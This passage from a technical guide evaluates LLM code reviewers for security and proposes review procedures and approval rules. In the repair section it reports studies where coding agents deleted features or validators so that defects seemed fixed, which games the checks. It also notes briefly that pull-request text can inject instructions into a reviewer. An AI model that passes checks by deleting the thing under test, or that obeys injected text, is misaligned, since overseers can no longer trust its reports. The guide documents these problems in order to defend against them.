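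Other studies also find that the effect depends on the model. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), models generally found more vulnerabilities when prompts asked for particular types than when prompts were open-ended. Claude did best with the specific prompts, but MiniMax did best with a simple general prompt and worst with a detailed specific one. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications* (2026) added CWE definitions and examples of bad code to a prompt. With these additions, GPT-4.1's F1 score rose to 0.93, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from about 0.77 to 0.68.

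Lu and colleagues always told the model the correct vulnerability class, which nobody can do for a new pull request. In the missing-context experiment in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li and colleagues also gave the model the real class and its description, along with the surrounding code. DeepSeek-R1's 67% accuracy in that experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether it would have thought of the class by itself.

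No published study appears to have deliberately given reviewers the wrong vulnerability class and measured the effect. The closest evidence comes from writing code rather than reviewing it. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) warns that a poor hint about a possible vulnerability can lead a model to miss the flaw or introduce a new one while fixing it. A wrong class might do similar harm in a review, but a team has to test this on its own reviewer.

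### Tools that cover only some classes

Some tools can't report certain vulnerability classes, however well the team words the prompt. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues compared five specialised detectors built on language models with two general coding agents and four traditional analysers. They chose eight classes and tested each tool only on those it supported. The table shows four of the specialised detectors and the two agents.

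| Tool | Classes tested |
|---|---|
| RepoAudit | Memory leak, use after free, null-pointer error |
| IRIS | Path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting, code injection |
| LLMDFA | Command injection, cross-site scripting |
| INFERROI | Resource leak |
| Codex and Claude Code | All eight |

IRIS needs a query template for each vulnerability class, and INFERROI looks only for resources that the program acquires but never releases. The eight classes don't include authorization bypass, so even a perfect result in this study wouldn't show that a tool could find the flaw in the invented pull request.

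A team should read the reviewer's documentation for exclusions, but a reviewer can also miss a class that the documentation doesn't mention. The safest check is to submit one plain example of every class the team cares about. For authorization bypass, the team could use the earlier `preview_report` function, keeping `download_report` and its check in the same file. If the reviewer misses a plain example every time, the team should look for a setting that excludes the class before improving the prompt.

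A tool can also stray from the class it was told to find. Li, Jiang and colleagues sorted 5,896 false alarms by cause and attributed only four to a model not following the prompt or the class definition. Four is probably an undercount, because they assigned each false alarm only one cause and considered this one last.

They attributed 3,734 of the false alarms, or 63.3%, to misidentified "program points", ordinary places in the code that the tool took for dangerous ones. IRIS, for example, treated `Map.put()`, which only stores a value in a table, as a place where an attack could do damage. In another case, a model mistook a variable named `new` for newly allocated memory and reported a possible null-pointer error. At worst, the variable had no initial value, which is a different class of flaw. The model therefore also got the class wrong, but this false alarm counts only as a misidentified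 program point.

### How to widen the search

The following procedure combines parts of these studies, though none of them tested the combination.

**1. List candidate classes from what the change touches.** The list should come from the diff, including its deleted lines, and from the surrounding code. The pull request's title is a poor guide because it describes what the author had in mind. A pull request called "Fix SQL injection in report search" may also remove an ownership check.

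| The change touches | Classes to consider |
|---|---|
| A record fetched by a number from the request, or a permission check | Authorization bypass (CWE-639), missing authorization (CWE-862) |
| A database command | SQL injection (CWE-89) |
| A file name or path | Path traversal (CWE-22), which reaches files outside the intended folder |
| Text that appears in a browser | Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) |
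| Memory that the program allocates and releases itself | Memory leak (CWE-401), use after free (CWE-416) |

The invented pull request matches the row for records and permissions because of `report_id` and the deleted comparison. It also matches the row for file paths because `FileResponse` opens the file at `report.path`. An ordinary program can find most of these matches by searching for function names.

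**2. Run an open search before any class-specific one.** The open search asks for security defects without naming a class, and the software saves its findings before the next search begins. This lets the reviewer report classes missing from the team's table. It also suits models that, like MiniMax, do better with general instructions.

**3. Search for each candidate class in a new model call.** *Representation Matters* (2026) uses a checklist that names the class and the dangerous operations to look for, then has the model trace where the data comes from and whether a check protects the operation. Adapted to the invented program, it might read:

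```text
Look for authorization bypass through a user-controlled key (CWE-639).
1. Find each place where the code fetches a record by a number from the request.
2. Find the check that ties the record to the project in the address.
   In this program, it usually compares report.project_id with project_id.
3. Confirm that the check runs before the code returns the record.
4. Quote the lines that support your answer.
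Report any other security defect you notice.
```

The line about `report.project_id` may matter more than the CWE number. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe a memory leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines that both Codex and Claude Code missed because neither identified `nlmsg_new` as the project's own function for allocating memory. When the researchers supplied a list of each project's functions for allocating and releasing memory, Codex's recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. They didn't publish false-alarm figures for this experiment. Permission checks are an equally good candidate for such a list, since most programs have their own names for them.

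**4. Test the reviewer with a deliberately wrong class.** The test reuses the baseline pairs and changes only the hint. It should include a related class and an unrelated one.

| Hint | Correct review of the vulnerable version | Correct review of the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reports the missing ownership check | Approves |
| "May contain authorization bypass" | Reports the missing ownership check | Approves |
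| "May contain an authentication flaw" | Rejects the hint and reports the missing ownership check | Approves |
| "May contain SQL injection" | Rejects the hint and reports the missing ownership check | Approves |

Two figures summarise the result:

```text
loss from the hint = share of targets identified without a hint
                   - share identified with a wrong hint
hint followed      = share of reviews that report the wrong class
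```

A reviewer given a wrong hint, such as injection, can check for injection, find none and stop, missing the real flaw. It can also report both the real flaw and an injection that doesn't exist. Reviews of the repaired version with the same hint show how often a wrong hint causes a false alarm in sound code.

The wording should present the hint as a possibility. If the instruction is "Check only for SQL injection", a reviewer that doesn't report ownership problems has followed it correctly. Many useful searches are limited to one class in this way, so the software should record a clean result as, for example, "no SQL injection found" and never as "safe".

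A multiple-choice test shows whether a model can tell the listed vulnerability classes apart, but not whether it would look for any of them without the list. *Exploring Automated Vulnerability Identification in JavaScript Code Using Large Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, in which each piece of code contains exactly one of five classes and the model must name it.

### Results by class

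A single recall figure may not show that a reviewer almost always misses one class of vulnerability. Li, Jiang and colleagues ran the two general agents on 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. The table shows the percentage each agent found.

| Class | Vulnerabilities | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak, C and C++ | 50 | 68 | 80 |
| Use after free | 25 | 40 | 36 |
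| Null-pointer error | 35 | 63 | 46 |
| Path traversal | 49 | 76 | 90 |
| Command injection | 11 | 18 | 45 |
| Cross-site scripting | 28 | 50 | 64 |
| Code injection | 17 | 41 | 88 |
| Resource leak, Java | 50 | 78 | 90 |
| All | 265 | 62 | 72 |

Claude Code found more flaws overall, but Codex did better on null-pointer errors. Leaks and path traversal make up more than half of the cases, so both tools' totals would be lower in a set with more use-after-free flaws. The command injection percentages are based on only 11 cases (Codex found two and Claude Code five), so a report by class should always include the number of cases.

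False alarms also need to be broken down by vulnerability class. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a 2026 paper, tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on synthetic web code. For SQL injection, command injection and path traversal, the model found nearly every flaw but also flagged 97% to 100% of the safe samples. For insecure cookies, it raised no false alarms but found only 8% of the flaws. Neither problem is visible in the model's overall F1 score of 0.65.

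Larger models do better on the familiar classes, though some still have gaps. In *ZeroFalse* (2025), models judged whether a static analyser's warnings were real. The leading models were reliable on injection and cross-site scripting, but only GPT-5 and Grok 4 kept high scores on weak cryptography and trust-boundary violations, where a program mixes trusted and untrusted data. The context tests also need separate results for each class, since Shahriar and colleagues found that an author's name or an earlier verdict affected some classes much more than others.

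### The cost of extra searches

Each extra search can wrongly flag more sound code. Suppose each search wrongly flags 2% of sound changes, independently of the others. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, one open search would wrongly flag about 20 of the 980 sound ones. Adding five class-specific searches to every review would raise that to about 112. Adding only two, chosen based on what each change touches, would raise it to about 58. Real searches probably share some of their mistakes, so the actual increase may be smaller.

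An open search can also be noisy. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, the least detailed open prompt produced the longest reports for half of the models, including one Claude report with 48 findings. The team should therefore measure each search's false alarms separately and drop any class-specific search that adds many objections but few real defects.

The agents in Li, Jiang and colleagues' study also differed greatly in how many false alarms they raised on current software. Claude Code raised 131 warnings, of which 103 were false, while Codex raised 44, of which nine were false. Codex did most of this labelling, so the comparison may favour it, although the researchers agreed with 94% of the 621 labels they checked by hand.

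On average, Codex cost $5.38 and took 15 minutes to search one project, or one part of a large project, for a single class. Claude Code cost $9.67 and took 13 minutes. At those rates, separate searches for all eight classes would cost about $43 with Codex and $77 with Claude Code. Reviewing a pull request should cost much less than scanning a whole project, but each additional class still adds to the cost. A team can limit the cost by running the full set of searches only on changes to sensitive code, such as `download_report`, and the open search on everything else.

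## Set the review procedure and decide what the reviewer may approve

The earlier tests each expose one kind of failure, but a team has to guard against all of them in the same pull request.

### Seven steps for one change

The order below suits a change that could do serious harm. No published study appears to have tested the whole sequence.

1. Run the mechanical checks for removals, including the old tests on the new code.
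2. Have the reviewer examine the diff and the repository without the description or the author's name, and save its findings.
3. Show the reviewer the description. It checks whether the code does what the author intended and whether the description leaves anything out.
4. In a separate model call, check each claim that the code is safe.
5. Turn the findings into tests with new inputs, and run them on the old and the new code.
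6. Give the change to a second reviewer that runs on another developer's model.
7. Send the open questions to a person who knows what the program is supposed to do.

The table applies these steps to the invented pull request and to the earlier `preview_report` change, which adds a function without an ownership check.

| Step | Invented pull request | `preview_report` | Failure it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
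| 1. Mechanical checks | List the deleted check and test; the old refusal test fails | Find nothing | An overlooked deletion |
| 2. Diff alone | The reviewer should report the lost comparison | The reviewer has to notice that `download_report` has a comparison and this function doesn't | A verdict that the description has swayed |
| 3. Description | It never mentions the deleted test | It may be accurate | An understated description |
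| 4. Claims | The middleware refutes the claim that the check was redundant | There may be no claim to check | A false assurance |
| 5. New inputs | Report 120 comes back | A preview of report 120 comes back | A false alarm, or a block for the wrong reason |
| 6. Second reviewer | Another chance to find the flaw | Another chance to find the flaw | A blind spot of one model |
| 7. Person | Confirms that projects must stay separate | Confirms the same | A mistake about a rule that isn't in the code |

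Almost every step can stop the invented pull request, so it needn't get through if the reviewer fails once. The procedure gives far less protection against the missing comparison in `preview_report`. If both reviewers overlook it, step 5 has no finding to turn into a test. A team can cover this case with a standing test that requests another project's record from every address containing a project number and a record number, whether or not a reviewer has objected.

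The team can block a change as soon as one review step proves a serious flaw, but it should approve the change only after every step has finished. If the reviewer crashes or can't open a file it needs, such as the middleware, the result is unknown and the change goes to a person.

### What running the code can establish

One failing test can prove that a flaw exists. A passing test shows only that the program gave the expected answer to that input. Suppose the tester logs in as a member of project 7 and makes three requests:

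| Address | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| `/projects/7/reports/70` | 200, file returned | 200, file returned |
| `/projects/12/reports/120` | 403, forbidden | 403, forbidden |
| `/projects/7/reports/120` | 404, not found | 200, file returned |

Someone who tried only the first two addresses would conclude that access control works, because only the last one combines a permitted project with another project's report. A test suite contains only the inputs that someone thought of and nobody has since deleted, so a passing suite is weak evidence about any other input.

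Running the code can't establish which answer is right. The 200 in the last row is a flaw only because the company wants its projects kept apart. The test environment can also hide a problem, for instance if its database contains only one project. A pull request can contain code that runs as soon as the tests start, so the tests should run on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or access to customer data.

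### When the reviewer also repairs the code

Many reviewers can now edit the change they are reviewing. If a defect disappears after such an edit, the reviewer may have deleted the feature that contained it instead of fixing it.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often this happens in 30 pull requests that each added a small feature to one of ten open-source projects. Five were correct, and the other 25 contained 31 planted defects. Most defects broke a project rule, such as one limiting which parts of the program may depend on which others, or one requiring a test for every new command.

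Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked on every pull request five times with each of three models. Working alone, it was told to review the change, fix any problems and keep the edits small. In the other setup, CodeAssure, a commercial checker, gave it the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, and warned it if it had removed a file that the pull request added. Wynter then repeated the runs with that warning turned off.

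A run counted as a repair only if every planted defect was gone, the feature was still there, and the code compiled. (For one project, Wynter could check only that the names used in the code existed.) The table gives the share of the 125 runs on defective pull requests.

| Model | Repaired, alone | Repaired, with checker | Feature deleted, alone | Feature deleted, with checker | Feature deleted, warning off |
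|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 10% | 6% | 15% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 25% | 2% | 23% |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 35% | 0% | 14% |

Fable, the largest model, deleted the feature most often when it worked alone. If scored only on whether the defect was gone, it would have received 80% instead of 45%. The simple warning about deleted files made a large difference. Without it, the repair rates with the checker fell to 54%, 70% and 85%, although the fall for Fable could be chance.

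The warning didn't catch every deletion. Across all the workflows, 21 Python repairs kept the new file but removed a validator, the code that checks incoming data, without replacing it. These repairs satisfied the project's dependency rule in the same way that the invented pull request "simplifies" a download. A search for removed guards could catch such repairs if the search pattern included validators.

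The agent made the opposite error on the five correct pull requests. Working alone, it made unnecessary code edits in 64% of runs with Haiku, 80% with Fable and 100% with Sonnet. In the remaining 20% of its runs, Fable deleted the feature. With the checker, which reported nothing to fix, the agent edited no code in 75 runs. But the agent working alone was told to review the change and fix any problems, while the agent with the checker was told only to fix a list of findings, which was empty. The result therefore doesn't show that a checker would stop needless edits by an agent with the broader instruction.

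The checker also had an advantage in the main comparison because it was configured with the kinds of rules that the planted defects broke. It detected all 31 defects, while nine free analysers with standard settings together detected eight. When the code itself revealed the defect, the models working alone succeeded in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. The checker helped mainly by supplying rules that the agent would otherwise have had to discover. The agent could also take a second pass when it had the checker, but not when it worked alone.

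GitHub Copilot's review, without custom instructions, did not significantly improve on the agent working alone. It led to repairs in 32% of runs with Haiku and 46% with Sonnet, and both models edited correct code in 12 of 15 runs after reading its comments. Wynter didn't test Copilot with the projects' rules in its instructions.

Wynter works for the company that sells CodeAssure, and the same team wrote the scoring program. The outcome of every run is public, but outsiders can't rescore the runs from the published data. The study is therefore better evidence for giving a reviewer the project's rules, and for scoring deletions separately, than for buying CodeAssure.

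A list of findings can also make an agent stop too soon. One pull request broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, though it had repaired all four calls every time when working alone.

Compiling is also weak evidence that a repair works. Of 851 repairs that looked right in the text, 50 didn't compile, and Wynter never ran the projects' tests on the ones that did. A team should treat every repair as a new change and start again at step 1. The team should also let the reviewer answer "no change needed", and ask for a test that fails before the repair and passes after it.

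### What a second reviewer adds

Yang and colleagues found that when Claude reviewers missed a defect, they usually approved the change, while GPT-6-Sol usually repaired the wrong code. A reviewer from another developer caught about two thirds of the defects a Claude reviewer had missed.

In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, a reviewer with 85% recall misses three of the 20 vulnerable ones. If a second reviewer caught two of those three, only one would remain. But the second reviewer would also add false alarms. If each reviewer had a false-alarm rate of 10% and their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would block about 186 sound changes, compared with 98 for a single reviewer.

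An objection from either reviewer should trigger step 5, so that a test settles the disagreement when a test is possible. Requiring both reviewers to object before blocking would reduce the false alarms, but a defect would get through whenever either reviewer missed it. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's verdict, because an earlier verdict can change what a model flags.

### The case for replacing human review

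*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that most changes no longer need a human reviewer. The essay presents no new data. Its strongest argument is that human review often protects less than it appears to. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft in which reviewers mostly discussed style, small improvements and the author's intentions, and seldom caught deep errors in logic. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews, and the author of a change often waits more than a day for an answer.

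Coding agents add to the problem by producing more code than people can read carefully. The code looks plausible and the tests pass, so a busy colleague approves it. An automated reviewer can read the surrounding files and run the tests for every change, at any hour. Monperrus would still keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, so the dispute is mainly about routine work.

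Some evidence suggests that reviewers look less closely over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The approval rate for pull requests written by humans fell over the same period. Fewer comments don't prove that more defects got through, since experienced reviewers may have learned which tasks an agent does well.

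A record of human participation can also be misleading. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that many pull requests by agents receive no review, and that some human comments on the rest direct the agent's work without assessing the code. Some people do still scrutinise such code, however. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

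### The case for keeping it

The best reason to keep a person in the review is that nothing the model can read may contain the deciding fact, such as a company's decision to let customers share their reports. A person can ask whoever made the decision, and can be held responsible for the approval if it turns out to be wrong.

Monperrus concedes that an automated reviewer may silently approve a change when a person would admit to being unsure, and may overlook the same mistakes that it makes when writing code. Text in a pull request can also contain instructions to the reviewer, and no defence against this is complete. Monperrus proposes requiring agreement among several independent reviewers and training them to admit uncertainty.

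### How both cases fare

Some claims in *The End of Code Review* don't fit the test results. Monperrus calls agents' reviews deterministic, but when Chen and colleagues repeated 44 reviews, one model's verdict changed in a quarter of them. The essay's main evidence of agents' ability is that they solve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench. Those tasks give the agent a description of the problem to fix, whereas a reviewer has to find out whether there is a problem.

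The two recall benchmarks suggest that people and models catch different things. Models found some of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 that earlier review had missed, but the tools in c-CRAB left most of the human reviewers' complaints unresolved. Relying on people or models alone would therefore miss some problems, though newer models may have changed how much each adds.

A failure at Anthropic is a reason not to rely on either. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 change that was supposed to clear Claude Code's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the program clear it again on every later turn, and users noticed that Claude Code had become forgetful and repetitive.

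The faulty change had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trial use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

Anthropic later ran its Code Review product on the same pull requests. With all the relevant repositories available, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. This shows that a newer model with enough context can find a bug that people and earlier automated reviews missed. However, the test covered only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, and the account gives no false-alarm rate.

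So there is good reason to keep human judgment for some changes, but having a person reread every diff may add little. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that code from a language model looks equally confident throughout, so reviewers can't tell which parts deserve the most attention. The earlier steps can help identify those parts. For the invented pull request, the person at step 7 would receive the two deleted lines, the refuted claim, the result for report 120 and one question: "Should members of one project be able to download another project's reports?" It is much harder to approve the change out of habit when faced with that question than when asked to look over a small cleanup.

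### Automatic approval in practice

Meta already lets software approve and merge many changes. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, which had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. For most automatically written changes, it works in four stages:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive areas, such as open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting law.
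2. A statistical model estimates the risk that the change will cause a production incident, and RADAR compares the estimate with a limit.
3. A language model reads the change. It must place every edit in a safe category, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
4. RADAR waits before merging, so that a person can still reject the change.

Each set of instructions for Meta's coding agent qualifies for RADAR only if, over the previous 60 days, its changes caused no incidents and few reverts (withdrawals of merged changes), and people rejected few of them. A daily cap limits how many of its changes RADAR can merge. Instructions with a strong record can use RADAR for the safest 50% of changes by estimated risk, while others can use it for only the safest 20%. For changes by human authors, the default is 5%.

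Meta reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These figures can't show that automated review is safer than human review, because RADAR selects changes with low estimated risk. A system that merged only spelling corrections might have even lower rates. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the groups aren't comparable, but they don't give results for human-reviewed changes with the same estimated risk. Some changes also skip the language model because engineers have approved the fixed transformation that produces them.

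The results do show that a company can approve many low-risk changes this way without an obvious rise in incidents, but it still has to select those changes correctly. RADAR's safe categories include removing dead code, and the invented pull request's author presents the ownership check as more or less dead code. RADAR's reviewer also looks for bypassed authentication, but that helps only if it detects that the deleted lines protected something. A fixed rule that sends every edit of a permission check to a person doesn't depend on the reviewer detecting this.

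Smaller teams can now buy similar tools. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes Claude Approvals, which Anthropic released in beta in November. The team writes its policy in a repository file, and Claude approves the changes the policy allows. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes that a change can merge without anyone touching it if GitHub's auto-merge is turned on. Anthropic warns that the product may miss vulnerabilities and recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode before requiring its approval for merging.

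Anthropic reports that its Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests from June to September, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures, and automated review was only one layer of the team's process. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%. The revert figures also leave out problems that nobody noticed.

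### Merge authority by possible harm

Some approval rules depend on who wrote the code. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that, after a series of outages, Amazon began requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. But Amazon told IT Brew that only one outage was related to AI and that none involved AI-generated code (*What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, 2026). Such a rule requires senior approval for a junior engineer's spelling correction but not for a senior engineer's change to the permission system.

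Possible harm is a better basis. The levels below are a starting point and draw on RADAR's exclusions and the failures described in earlier sections.

| Possible harm | Examples | Who may approve | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and easy to undo | Spelling, comments, formatting, added tests | The automated reviewer | Mechanical checks find no removals |
| Limited and quickly visible | Page layout, an internal chart | The automated reviewer, after a trial period | Tests check the changed behavior; daily cap; delay before merging |
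| Serious or hard to notice | Permissions, login, payments, personal data, removed guards or tests, build settings | The person responsible for that code | All seven steps |
| Irreversible or regulated | Deleting customer data, financial controls | Two people, one of whom answers for the rule concerned | All seven steps, plus a rehearsal on a copy of the data |

The part of a change that could do the most harm determines its level. Wherever possible, fixed rules should assign the level based on which files and functions the change touches. The title and the size of the diff are unreliable guides, because the author picks the title and a small diff can do great damage. The invented pull request removes only two lines from the program, but they belong to a permission check, so a person has to approve it.

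How soon someone would notice a defect matters as much as how much harm it would do. Users complain about a broken page layout within the hour, but a download function that doesn't check who owns a report still works for every customer who requests only their own, so months could pass without a complaint, an incident or a revert.

Added tests can go through automatically, but edits to existing tests shouldn't. The earlier change that pointed the refusal test at report 99999 changed only a test, and it left the ownership rule unprotected. cubic's *auto approval*, the documentation of another commercial reviewer, gives test-only changes as an example of low-risk work, but RADAR doesn't allow automatic merging for any set of agent instructions with "test" in its name.

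The approval policy and the reviewer's instructions belong at the third level too. The software should read both from the main branch, so that a pull request can't change the rules for its own approval.

A team should decide separately whether a reviewer may block changes and whether it may approve them. The team can allow blocking first, because a wrong block usually delays a change, while a wrong approval can expose customers' data. The reviewer should block only if it gives a specific diagnosis with evidence, or if a test reproduces the problem. It can post its other findings as comments.

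A record with no harmful approvals is weak evidence of safety unless it covers many changes. If a reviewer approves 100 changes and none causes harm, the true rate of harmful approvals could still be as high as about 3%, the upper limit of a 95% interval. It takes about 3,000 harmless approvals to bring that limit down to 0.1%. During an observe-only trial, when the reviewer's approval can't merge a change, the team can also submit the defective versions from its paired tests to see which ones the reviewer would have approved.

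### Re-testing after a model or prompt update

A reviewer's record applies only to the configuration that was tested, because a small edit can change how the reviewer performs. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after its release. In March, it had also lowered the default amount of reasoning, a change it reversed after users complained. Claude Code is a coding agent rather than a dedicated reviewer, but automated reviewers depend on the same kinds of settings.

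Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's main instructions, and removes lines one at a time to measure their effect. For changes that might reduce quality, it has added a waiting period and a gradual release. A team can adapt this routine to its own reviewer:

1. Record the full configuration: model version, reasoning setting, instructions, tools, severity threshold and the repositories the reviewer can open.
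2. When any of these changes, suspend the reviewer's authority to approve. It can still comment.
3. Rerun a fixed set of cases, with the same number of runs and the same grader as before. The set should include the baseline pairs, the altered contexts, the false claims, the removals and a plain example of each vulnerability class.
4. Compare the old and new results case by case, for sound code as well as defective code.
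5. Run the new version on defects that escaped earlier reviews, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7, and add each new escape to the set.
6. Run both versions side by side on current pull requests in observe-only mode. Then restore the authority to approve, starting with the least harmful changes.
7. Repeat the test on a schedule even if nobody has changed anything, because a vendor can replace the model or a default setting under the same product name.

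The team should change one thing at a time where it can. If it installs a new model and rewrites the instructions on the same day, improvements from the model may keep the team from noticing that the new instructions are worse.

A small set of cases won't reveal a small loss in accuracy. If an update fails three of 100 cases that the old version got right, and fixes none that the old version got wrong, the difference could easily be chance. Six new failures and no fixes would be statistically significant. The team therefore shouldn't wait for significance when a newly failed case is serious. If the reviewer used to find the missing ownership check in all five runs and now finds it in two, the team should run that case another 20 times before letting the new version approve anything.
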